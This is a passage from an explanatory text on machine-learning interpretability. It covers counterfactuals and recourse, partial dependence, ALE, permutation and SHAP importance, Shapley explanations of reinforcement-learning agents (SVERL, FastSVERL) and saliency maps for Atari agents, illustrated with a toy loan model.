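The nearest input with a different prediction may not occur in reality. For the homeowner, that input is a high earner in the second district. For an image, it may look the same as the original to a person, in which case researchers call it an adversarial example. An adversarial example shows that the model is fragile but is no use as advice.

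One remedy is to require that the new input resemble real data. *FACE*, by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2020), links similar cases in a dataset and looks for a path through regions with many cases to one with the desired prediction. For our homeowner, this means changing the postcode along with the income. The result is more realistic, but the postcode change has no effect on the score. The nearest input is therefore better for explaining what caused the refusal, even if no such person exists.

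### Many answers to choose from

Often any of several similarly small changes would reverse a prediction. In an example from *Algorithmic Recourse* by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), a lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. A salary of $100,000 would be enough, and so would savings of $30,000 or many combinations of the two. An applicant shown only one of these options doesn't learn about the others, and which one is shown depends on how the lender chooses to measure the size of a change.

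DiCE, a method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, looks for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. It rewards inputs that get the desired prediction, stay close to the original and differ from each other. For two counterfactuals at a distance D from each other, the reward for diversity is

1 − 1/(1 + D)²

This is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if D = 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart. Users can also specify which features may change and within what range.

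Diversity alone doesn't guarantee useful choices. For the low-income renter, "high income, own home, first district" and "high income, own home, second district" differ by one feature, so the formula rewards the pair, even though both require the same two changes that matter, a higher income and owning a home.

### From a changed input to advice

Many counterfactuals don't give a person recourse, which is the ability to reverse a decision by changing things within their control. When Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a model of law students' grades, some counterfactuals changed the student's race. These counterfactuals are useful evidence that the model uses race, but the student can't act on them.

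Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes that a person could make, and score each by its difficulty. For models that are weighted sums, a solver then finds the easiest set of changes that reverses the prediction, or proves that none exists. Abductive explanations can also prove that a person has no recourse. Our homeowner's low income alone guarantees the refusal, so if they can't raise their income, they can't reverse it. Vidal and Ferry count such guarantees among the main advantages of exact optimisation over heuristic search, which may miss a solution that exists.

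In practice, changing one feature often changes others. In the example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, the applicant saves 30% of any additional salary. A raise of $10,000 therefore also adds $3,000 to savings, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. A raise of about 13% is enough, whereas the counterfactual that changes only the salary requires 33%. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore search for the actions that require the least effort, taking their effects on other features into account, rather than for the nearest input. This requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which lenders seldom have, and a wrong model would produce wrong advice.

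Advice can also fail if the lender replaces the model before the applicant has acted. Counterfactuals are especially vulnerable because the search stops as soon as the prediction changes. An applicant who saves exactly $30,000 will be refused if the lender raises the threshold by $1,000. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for changes that work for the worst model within a chosen range around the current one. If the threshold could rise to $235,000, the advice would be to save $32,000. This safer advice takes more effort to follow, and the extra effort is wasted if the model stays the same.

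A safety margin doesn't help if the new model uses different features. Vidal and Ferry note that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. If our bank's retrained model used the postcode in place of income, a homeowner in the second district who earned more as advised but didn't move would still score 0.3 and be refused again. The advice to earn more and also move to the first district looked less faithful, but it would have worked under both formulas. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) found the same pattern on real data in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. Counterfactuals that resembled real cases were more likely to work across different models than the smallest possible changes were, but they required larger changes from the applicant.

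## How can a model's behaviour be described across all its inputs?

A bank's risk office or a regulator usually wants to know how a model treats applicants in general, and an explanation of one applicant's result can't show this. Some global methods plot a curve of how the output varies with a feature, and others give each feature a single importance score. A global surrogate approximates the whole model with a simpler one.

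### Partial dependence and the curves behind it

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in 2001. To find the height of the curve at a value x, we give every row of the data that value, leave the row's other features alone, run the model and average the outputs:

PD(x) = (1/N) Σ f(x, other features of row i)

The curve shows what the average output would be if everyone had the same value for a feature. If every loan applicant had a low income, half would score 0.2 and half 0.3, for an average of 0.25. If everyone had a high income, the average would be 0.75. The curve for home ownership rises from 0.35 to 0.65, and the curve for the postcode is flat at 0.5. Interventional SHAP uses the same averages when only one feature is known.

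Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting a separate curve for each row, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. It rises by 0.5 with income, but the individual curves rise from 0.3 to 1.0 for homeowners and from 0.2 to 0.5 for everyone else. The different slopes reveal an interaction between income and home ownership that the average hides.

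Averaging can hide a feature's effect. Goldstein and colleagues trained boosted trees on 1,000 simulated cases. One feature raised the outcome in about half the cases and lowered it equally steeply in the rest, depending on the sign of another feature. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, although the feature had a large effect in almost every case. The curves for individual cases showed both slopes.

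They found a milder version in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to predict home values in areas of Boston. Partial dependence on the age of the homes was almost flat. They shifted the individual curves to start at zero so that they could be compared, and coloured them by the number of rooms per home. Predicted values tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones.

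### Curves for correlated features

Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every row, including rows where that value would never occur. This caused no problem with the original loan formula, but suppose again that the software returns 0 whenever income and postcode don't match. Partial dependence on income would then rise from 0.125 to 0.375 instead of from 0.25 to 0.75, even though no real applicant's score has changed.

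*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how the problem arises in a fitted model. Apley fitted a regression tree to 200 simulated points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂². Partial dependence was much too high for low values of x₁ because it averaged in the tree's predictions for low x₁ combined with high x₂, where there were no data and the predictions were far too large.

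One remedy is to average only over rows whose real value of x₁ is close to the one of interest. This avoids impossible inputs, but because rows with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, the curve for x₁ includes the effect of x₂. For the loan model, the curve for the postcode would reproduce the gap of 0.5 between the two districts.

Apley's own method, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. It divides the feature's range into intervals. For each row in an interval, it runs the model with the feature set to the interval's upper edge and again with it set to the lower edge, keeping the row's other features fixed. It averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

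ALE(x) = Σ average of [f(upper edge, other features) − f(lower edge, other features)] − constant

The sum runs over the intervals up to x, and the constant makes the curve average zero. In Apley's example, each difference is (upper + x₂²) − (lower + x₂²), so the effect of x₂ cancels. The ALE curves were close to the true effects for the tree and for neural networks trained on 50 simulated datasets. For many of those networks, partial dependence was too inaccurate to be of much use. ALE needs two model runs per row, however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence needs one run per row for each point on the curve, which is 25 times as many for a 50-point curve.

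ALE measures something narrower, which is how the output responds to small changes in a feature among cases that already have roughly that value. The differences at different points come from different rows, so the whole curve may not describe any individual case. Interactions make the curve even harder to interpret. For the model x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ, partial dependence on x₁ is flat at zero, but the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, which is U-shaped when ρ is positive (Apley's version omits the division by two). Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises looking at the interaction itself.

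ALE also relies on small steps to stay near the data, but a yes-or-no feature has only one step. For income in the loan model, ALE therefore gives the same rise as partial dependence, 0.5 with the original formula and 0.25 with the error check.

### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, gives a number instead of a curve. It shuffles one column of the data, so that each row gets another row's value for that feature, and measures how much worse the model predicts:

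importance = average loss with the column shuffled − average loss with the original data

The loss measures error, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before it, instead of subtracting, and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and 1 means that it makes no difference. They also average over all pairs of rows instead of using one random shuffle.

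We can also measure how much shuffling a feature's values changes the model's output, which doesn't require knowing the real outcomes. If we shuffle income in the loan data, about half the applicants get the opposite value, which changes their score by 0.7 if they own a home and by 0.3 if they rent. The average change over all applicants is therefore 0.25. Shuffling home ownership changes the score by 0.15 on average, and shuffling the postcode doesn't change it.

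Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that when a model predicts perfectly, the rise in squared error equals the average squared change in output. If the bank's scores were exactly right, both would be 0.145 for income and 0.065 for home ownership.

Shuffling creates the same impossible inputs as partial dependence. With the error check in place, shuffling the postcode would change the average score by 0.25, as much as shuffling income. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue against all methods that alter features independently and reuse the trained model. In their main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. When they gave two of the features a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance tended to rank those two above others with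 the same weight.

They trace the error to how flexible models behave away from the data. In a simpler simulation, only x₁ affected the outcome, but x₂ was closely correlated with it. With such data, some splits in a random forest use x₂ instead of x₁. This hardly affects predictions for real cases, but it affects them a great deal when shuffling separates the two features. The error arises differently in neural networks. A hundred networks trained on the same data disagreed much more away from the data than near it, and these arbitrary variations made features look more important.

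Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with larger samples. Correlating two of the features increased their importance for random forests but barely changed it for linear models and neural networks. A model that extrapolates sensibly can therefore avoid this inflation.

Their linear regression on the Boston housing data, which included interactions between pairs of features, had the same problem. Shuffling a feature that describes land zoning raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average home value for every area would have given an error of only about 84, so the model's predictions for shuffled inputs were worse than using the average. SHAP values were also affected. For one area with a predicted value of 6, in thousands of dollars, the property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. The calculation had used predictions as low as −1,000. The random forest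 was much less affected, probably because a tree's predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data and so can't go outside their range.

### Conditional shuffling and retraining

One response is to shuffle a feature only in ways that are consistent with the others. Fisher and colleagues describe predicting the feature from the other features, shuffling the prediction errors between rows, and adding them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can still produce values outside the data, so they first transform each feature to a normal distribution, then convert the results back. On the housing data, the importance of the zoning feature fell from about 220 to 0.72. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the transformed features are jointly normal, but real data may not meet this condition.

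The greater drawback is that conditional importance measures only what a feature adds to the information in the others. In the loan data, the postcode predicts income perfectly, so there are no errors to shuffle and income gets an importance of zero, even though the formula depends on income as much as before.

Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional value as the ground truth in the ten-feature simulation, where it falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for each of the two correlated features. By that standard, ordinary shuffling is badly wrong even for a linear model. But the linear model gives those features the same weight as three others, and ordinary shuffling correctly shows this. Only the increase for random forests is clearly an error. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), the two kinds of importance often differ drastically when features are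 highly correlated, and both have serious shortcomings.

Another response is to train a second model without the feature, or with its column shuffled, and compare the two models' errors. Neither model then has to predict far from its training data. Hooker and colleagues found that in their simulation both methods ranked the features in the same order as conditional shuffling, apart from random variation. On data about hourly bicycle rentals, they found that temperature was among the more important features under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because other features carried much of the same information.

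This doesn't show that the original model made little use of temperature. Fisher and colleagues point out that comparing two models measures how much the training procedure depends on a feature, not how much either model relies on it. If the bank retrained its model without income, the new model could use the postcode instead and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues also recommend removing correlated features together. If the original scores are exactly right, removing both income and postcode raises the lowest possible squared error in the loan example from 0 to 0.0725.

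All these alternatives need extra modelling, either of the outcome or of how the features depend on each other. The calculation also has to be repeated for each feature, whereas ordinary shuffling only requires running the existing model.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce the original model's outputs on many inputs. Hooker and colleagues favour additive surrogates, which give each feature its own curve and sum the results. Fitting an additive surrogate to real inputs avoids impossible combinations of feature values, and its curves can replace partial dependence plots.

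On the bank's real applicants, the best additive surrogate is 0.1 + 0.5 × income + 0.3 × home, the same sum that LIME finds with equal weights. It accounts for 89% of the variance in the scores, but it wrongly approves the high-income renters, who are a quarter of all applicants. Because income and postcode always match, we can't tell from the fit which of them the bank uses.

ProPublica's linear model of the COMPAS scores had this weakness. Fisher and colleagues considered every model, within a broad class, that imitated the scores nearly as well as the best one did. They calculated the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among those models, and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the imitations relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. For the loan model,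 the same approach gives the postcode an importance ranging from 0 to at least 0.145, which is the importance of income in the bank's formula. The range is wide because the scores of real applicants reveal little about the formula.

### Averaged SHAP values

Many analysts turn SHAP into a global measure by calculating it for many inputs and averaging. A plain average would cancel out. Income's SHAP value is 0.30 for a homeowner with a high income and −0.30 for one with a low income, and for renters it is 0.20 and −0.20. The usual solution is to ignore the signs:

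importance = average of |φᵢ| over the data

This gives 0.25 for income, 0.15 for home ownership and 0 for the postcode. It measures how far each feature typically moves a prediction from the average, when Shapley's rule divides the credit among the features. The other common choice, according to Whitehouse and colleagues, is the average squared SHAP value, which gives more weight to features that matter a lot in a few cases.

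Analysts often drop features with a low average SHAP value, but Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can affect the output even when its average is zero. In their example, the data for two features form a ring and the output varies with both, yet the first feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. The calculation also uses the model's outputs for inputs off the ring, which never occur, and the researchers chose those outputs to make the values zero.

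Their remedy is to shuffle every column independently and calculate SHAP values for the shuffled rows. They prove that if a feature's average SHAP value is small on these data, removing the feature has little effect on the model's output. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, even if it estimates the true values poorly. The method deliberately includes impossible inputs, so a feature could get a high score because of its effect on cases that never arise. The method is therefore better at showing that a feature is safe to drop than at showing that it matters for real cases.

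### Why correct rankings disagree

The table compares the importance measures on the loan model. The last row covers the case where all homeowners repay their loans and no renters do, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0.

| Measure | Income | Home | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score after shuffling | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average change in score after conditional shuffling | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
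| Average absolute SHAP value (interventional) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling, if the scores are exactly right | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling, if only homeowners repay | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

In the last case, the model's squared error is 0.195 whether or not we shuffle income, because real incomes predict repayment no better than shuffled ones. The model still relies heavily on income to set the scores, but this doesn't make them more accurate. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature should therefore look at changes in its output. The change in loss is more useful for finding which features the bank must record carefully to keep its predictions accurate.

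Shapley's rule can divide a model's accuracy, instead of its output, among the features. Whitehouse and colleagues describe two such methods, SAGE and SPVIM, whose coalition function is the best predictive performance achievable with a given set of features. If only homeowners repay, these methods would give all the credit to home ownership.

Averaged SHAP values and the changes in output from shuffling a feature agree for the loan model, but they can rank features differently when interactions are strong. One example is the model 3x₁ + 4x₂x₃, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average absolute SHAP values are 3 for x₁ and 2 for each of the others, so x₁ ranks first. Shuffling x₁ changes the output by 3 on average, while shuffling x₂ or x₃ changes it by 4, so x₁ ranks last. The rankings differ because Shapley's rule splits the product's contribution between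 x₂ and x₃, but shuffling either one affects the whole product.

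## What can Shapley values explain about a reinforcement-learning agent?

Shapley's rule can divide any number among the features that help determine it, so anyone explaining an agent must first choose the number. The loan model has one obvious output, its score. An agent assigns a probability to each action and goes on to collect a return, and many training methods also produce an estimate of that return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call these behaviour, outcome and prediction. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), defines a separate coalition function for each. It extends their 2023 conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*.

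### Three coalition functions

SVERL explains one state s at a time. The background data are the states the agent meets when it follows its policy, weighted by how often it meets them. Suppose that only the features in a coalition C are known. For behaviour, the coalition function averages the probability of an action a over the states that fit what is known:

behaviour(C) = average of π(s′, a) over visited states s′ that match s on C

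Here π(s′, a) is the probability that the policy chooses a in state s′. This is conditional SHAP applied to the policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that this rule approximates the policy's probabilities with the lowest squared error of any rule that uses only the features in C.

Prediction uses the same average for an estimate V̂ of the return, which may come from the agent or from an outside observer:

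prediction(C) = average of V̂(s′) over the same states

Outcome is different, because it requires running the environment:

outcome(C) = expected return from s if the agent acts on behaviour(C) whenever it is in s, and follows its usual policy everywhere else

When a feature of state s is hidden, the agent is still in s but has less information about it. Hiding the feature can therefore change the return only by changing what the agent does in s.

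### A prize on the left or the right

Suppose a prize worth 0 or 10 lies to an agent's left or right, with all four combinations equally common. The agent sees the prize's side and value, steps to that side and collects the prize, which ends the episode. Stepping the other way earns nothing. We want to explain the state "right, 10", where the agent goes right, and we assume the estimate of its return is accurate.

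| Known features | Behaviour: chance of going right | Outcome: return obtained | Prediction: return estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Side | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Prize size | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **Credit for side** | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Credit for prize size** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The third row shows how outcome and prediction differ. An agent that observes only the prize's size has to guess the side, so it collects 5 on average. An estimator given only the size predicts 10, because it is predicting the return of an agent that observes everything and always finds the prize.

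The last column (prediction) applies SHAP to the agent's value estimate. It correctly explains why this state is better than average, but not why the agent succeeds. It can seem to show that the agent succeeds because of the prize's size, which the agent doesn't use. Hiding the size would leave the agent's return unchanged, while hiding the side would halve it.

SHAP would give a similar explanation for an agent that picks a side by tossing a coin. An accurate estimate of that agent's return is 5 when the prize is worth 10 and 0 otherwise, so the size gets 2.5, less than for the other agent, and the side still gets 0. Outcome distinguishes the two agents because it gives the coin-tosser zero for both features.

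Beechey and colleagues found the same contrast in Tic-Tac-Toe. Their agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the expected return is always zero. In one position, the agent must block the opponent's line or lose. The Shapley values for prediction are zero for every square, since the estimate never varies. The Shapley values for outcome are highest for the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

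Explaining an agent's predictions can still give hints about its behaviour. In a dice game where the goal is a total of at least 10, a die gets negative credit in exactly the states where the best policy re-rolls it. This doesn't hold in general, and in the prize example the prediction gives no hint of which way to go.

### What earlier applications explained

Saulières counts 13 works that used SHAP to explain agents' actions and three that used LIME. Beechey and colleagues say that earlier Shapley-based work often left unclear what it was explaining, and that none of it explained outcomes.

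Some researchers working on traffic signals and on emergency control of power grids applied SHAP to the value estimate. They therefore explained the agent's predictions, not why it acted as it did or why it succeeded.

Others applied SHAP to the action itself. This makes sense if the action is a quantity such as a steering angle, since the average of two angles is another angle, but it fails if the action is a choice from a list. Suppose 1 stands for left, 2 for straight on and 3 for right. If the agent would go left or right equally often given the known features, the average is 2, which means straight on. SVERL avoids this problem by explaining each action's probability separately.

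Rizzo and colleagues used Shapley values to explain a traffic-light controller's action probabilities, but Beechey and colleagues object that the study did not specify the background data. Wäldchen and colleagues trained an agent with some features masked, but limited how many they masked at once to keep training stable. Their method could therefore miss a feature that matters only when most of the others are unknown.

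The three applications of LIME also concern an agent's behaviour. According to Saulières, Dethise and colleagues studied Pensieve, an agent that chooses the quality of streamed video, by averaging each feature's contribution to its choices over many states. The other two applications were to a heating and ventilation controller and a defence against cyberattacks.

Newer work also explains policies this way. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to an agent that runs industrial compressed-air systems. It plots SHAP values against sensor readings to check whether the agent responds in a physically plausible way. These plots can show an odd response to pressure, but not which readings help the agent save energy, because that concerns the outcome of its actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning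 using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) also explains the policy's output and follows SVERL in averaging over the states the agent visits.

### Comparing a state with the agent's other states

SVERL's attributions depend on which other states the agent visits. If the prize were on the right in 90% of states instead of half, an agent that knew nothing would go right 90% of the time. The credit given to the prize's side would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 for behaviour and from 5 to 1 for outcome, even though the agent follows the same rule in the same state.

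SVERL can credit a feature that the agent ignores, as conditional SHAP can with the loan applicant's postcode. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a car follows the arrows on road signs, which also show the distance to its destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the sign, so each gets 0.25 for the right turn. The interventional version would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0.

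They defend their choice by citing the problem of impossible inputs. They add that neural networks usually use every input to some extent, but a distance that the network uses only slightly should get slight credit, not half.

The same journey shows that a feature can affect behaviour without affecting the outcome. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, so neither feature gets credit for the return. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 per move and gains 10 on arrival, so turning correctly returns 9 and guessing returns 4 on average. The arrow and the distance each get half the difference, 2.5.

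Negative credit is easy to misread, because a feature can receive it without lowering the return of an agent that sees every feature. In a small grid where the agent always takes the shortest path, one state's x-coordinate gets about 0.33 credit for outcome and its y-coordinate gets about −0.17. Seen alone, the y-coordinate makes the state look like a neighbouring one where the agent should go east, which is the wrong move here. The agent sees both coordinates and moves correctly, and hiding only the y-coordinate would not change its return.

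Beechey and colleagues misinterpreted Shapley values in their own 2023 paper. They accidentally swapped the credit for a taxi's x- and y-coordinates, yet still explained the swapped values by considering only some of the coalitions. They now warn that SVERL measures statistical contributions and does not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

Attributions for behaviour and prediction are also hard to summarise over a whole policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's average credit over the visited states is always zero for both. Attributions for outcome can have a non-zero average. In the original prize example, the side is credited with 5 when the prize is worth 10 and 0 when it is worth nothing, for an average of 2.5, which is exactly what the agent gains per episode from seeing its surroundings.

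### FastSVERL: learning the attributions

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) address the amount of computation these explanations require. An exact explanation requires averaging over the states for every coalition. Their largest test has 36 features, which form about 69 billion coalitions, and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, so a single explanation could require about 2 × 10²² terms. Explanations of outcome are even harder to compute, because every pair of a state and a coalition defines a different policy whose return must be estimated.

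Their method, FastSVERL, trains a neural network to approximate the coalition function for behaviour. The network receives a state in which a special marker replaces the hidden features, and it is trained to predict the policy's action probabilities for the complete state. In the prize example, with the side hidden and a size of 10, the correct output is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. The network receives the same input in all these cases, so its mean squared error is smallest if it outputs 0.5, which is the coalition function's value. Another network learns the coalition function for prediction in the same way.

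To explain outcomes, another network estimates the return from any state, given the state being explained and which of its features are known. This network can learn from new runs, in which the agent acts on partial information when it is in the state being explained, or from experience saved during the agent's original training. A final network, based on FastSHAP, outputs the credit for all features at once.

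Beechey and Şimşek prove that the networks for behaviour and prediction would give exact results if they were flexible enough and training found the best possible fit. They have no such proof for outcome, because methods that estimate returns with deep networks are generally not guaranteed to converge.

The main test of FastSVERL used Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code and receives clues after each guess. The smallest version has 8 features and 53 states, few enough to compute exact values for comparison. In 20 runs, the mean squared error of every network used to explain outcomes, including the behaviour network, fell below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical error of about 0.1, which matters if a feature's credit is only 0.25. Networks trained on the outputs of other networks were less accurate than those trained on exact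 values.

For larger games, they measured how many training updates the behaviour networks needed before their error stopped falling, averaged over 10 runs:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates for the coalition function | Updates for the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

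The number of updates hardly changed while the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold. This is encouraging about the amount of computation needed, but it doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, since nobody can compute the exact Shapley values for these games. In a separate test on grids, where the networks had to reach a fixed error, the number of updates grew with the number of states. Adding features without adding states made little difference.

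An example from the largest game shows why an explanation's accuracy is hard to judge by eye. Codes in this game have four letters, each A, B or C, and the agent is about to guess CCCB. FastSVERL gives most of the credit to the second, third and fourth guesses and almost none to the first. Beechey and Şimşek find this logical because the later guesses show that the code contains one B and three Cs, and they call the first guess redundant.

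But the first guess is needed to identify the code. The later guesses, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, leave two possible codes, CCCB and CCBC. The first guess, AACA, had one correct letter in the correct place, which fits only CCCB because its third letter is C. Perhaps the agent ignored this clue and was lucky, or perhaps the approximation missed the clue's influence. We can't tell which from a plausible interpretation of the explanation. Beechey and Şimşek ran no user studies and call them an essential next step.

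### Old data and changing policies

FastSVERL needs states that the current policy visits, but collecting them may be expensive or impossible. Beechey and Şimşek therefore also tried using states saved during the agent's training, when it followed earlier policies. They give each saved step the weight

π(s, a) / π_old(s, a)

which is the chance that the current policy would take the recorded action, divided by the chance under the policy that took it. In the smallest Mastermind game, this reduced the error but did not match the accuracy of fresh data. In a small grid, the raw weights made the results worse than no weights at all, and the method only helped once the weights in each batch added up to 1. Reweighting also can't supply states that the earlier policies never reached.

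Explanations also go out of date while an agent is still learning, and keeping them current can take far more updates than training the agent. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors in the explanations jumped when the agent improved quickly, but they stayed fairly low with 10 or 50.

FastSVERL can work without the network for the behaviour or prediction coalition function. At each training step, it instead picks one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's probability in that state. Single picks are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. For behaviour in the smallest game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using the exact coalition function. It saved little for outcome, where estimating returns takes most of the effort. It also needs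 matching saved states, which are hard to find when features vary continuously because exact values seldom repeat.

### What remains unexplained

Even exact SVERL attributions leave out an agent's plans. When its battery is low, the delivery robot charges for a return of 9 instead of delivering one parcel for a return of 1. When its battery is full, it delivers at once. If the two battery levels are equally common and we hide the reading when the battery is low, the robot charges half the time and gets 5 on average, so the reading earns a credit of 4 for outcome. The robot does gain that much from seeing the reading, but the credit gives no information about the later delivery. An agent that searches ahead and one that has memorised the same actions would also get identical explanations.

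Shapley values are also harder to use when an agent has memory. The Mastermind agent doesn't need memory, because each state includes all the earlier guesses and clues. Other agents carry information from step to step in the internal values of a neural network. An explanation that covers only the current observation misses the influence of those values, but including them as features assigns credit to numbers a reader can't interpret.

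The attributions also do not explain how training produced the policy. If two agents learned the same policy from different rewards, SVERL would explain their behaviour identically. Saulières lists a few methods that instead look for the states that most affected an agent's training.

Finally, SVERL must be given a list of features. Pixels are a poor choice because the surrounding pixels usually reveal the one we hide. *ReShap* (2026) uses a neural network to reduce each image to a shorter list of features, applies SHAP to those, and fits a simple surrogate to the agent's actions. The explanation is shorter, but someone still has to work out what each extracted feature represents.

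## What do saliency maps show about a reinforcement-learning agent?

Many agents receive only an image of their surroundings, so their features are thousands of pixels. A saliency map marks the parts of the image to which the agent's output is most sensitive. Most of the research is on agents that play old Atari video games. In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and in Pong it tries to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle.

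### Four ways to draw a map

The simplest method uses gradients. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write the map for an action value as

w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s

A gradient saliency map gives each pixel the rate at which the action value changes as the pixel gets brighter. Researchers also call it a Jacobian map, because a table of such rates is a Jacobian. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps hard to interpret, because changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image unlike any real game screen.

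They blur a small region of the screen instead. The altered image for a location (i, j) is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here I is the current image, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades to 0 around it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The saliency of the location is

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of scores that the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities. A second map uses the same formula with the agent's estimate of its return in place of u. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, without adding the sharp edges that a grey square would.

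Iyer and colleagues also proposed object masking, in which a program finds each object on the screen and paints over it in the background colour. The object's saliency is the action value before masking minus the value after. A positive saliency means that the object raises the agent's estimate of the action's value.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that these methods highlight things unrelated to the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen changes the value of every move, so the older methods highlight the queen although it plays no part in the tactic that the program chose. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first turns the action values into shares that add up to 1:

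P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over all actions b. If â is the chosen action and s′ the altered state, the saliency is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â) and K = 1/(1 + D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the alteration changes the relative shares of the other actions. S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low.

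Suppose an agent has three actions with values 2, 1 and 0 and takes the first. The table shows the results of three of the formulas when hiding an object changes these values. The blurring formula is applied here to the action values.

| Hidden object | New action values | Blurring formula | Object masking | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
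| C | 2, 1, 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.51 |

Hiding A makes every action worse by the same amount and leaves the choice unchanged, so SARFA correctly scores it zero. Hiding B or C would change the agent's choice, so both are causes of the decision. Object masking misses C because hiding it doesn't change the value of the chosen action. Hiding C lowers the chosen action's share by more than hiding B does (0.55 against 0.45), but SARFA ranks C below B because it gives a lower score to any feature that also affects the other actions. That ranking seems wrong if we want to know why the agent chose this action over another.

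To evaluate SARFA, Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the marked pieces better than the older maps did, and chess players solved more puzzles with the help of SARFA's maps. But a match with human reasoning doesn't show that a map is faithful to the agent, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*.

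### From a map to a story about the agent

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their saliency maps could reveal a flaw they had planted in some agents. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most likely move, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random ones. Both groups played well and their play looked alike, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. The researchers also made maps for an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. In these, the agent didn't seem to track the ghosts, which led the researchers to notice that it lost no reward when a ghost caught it.

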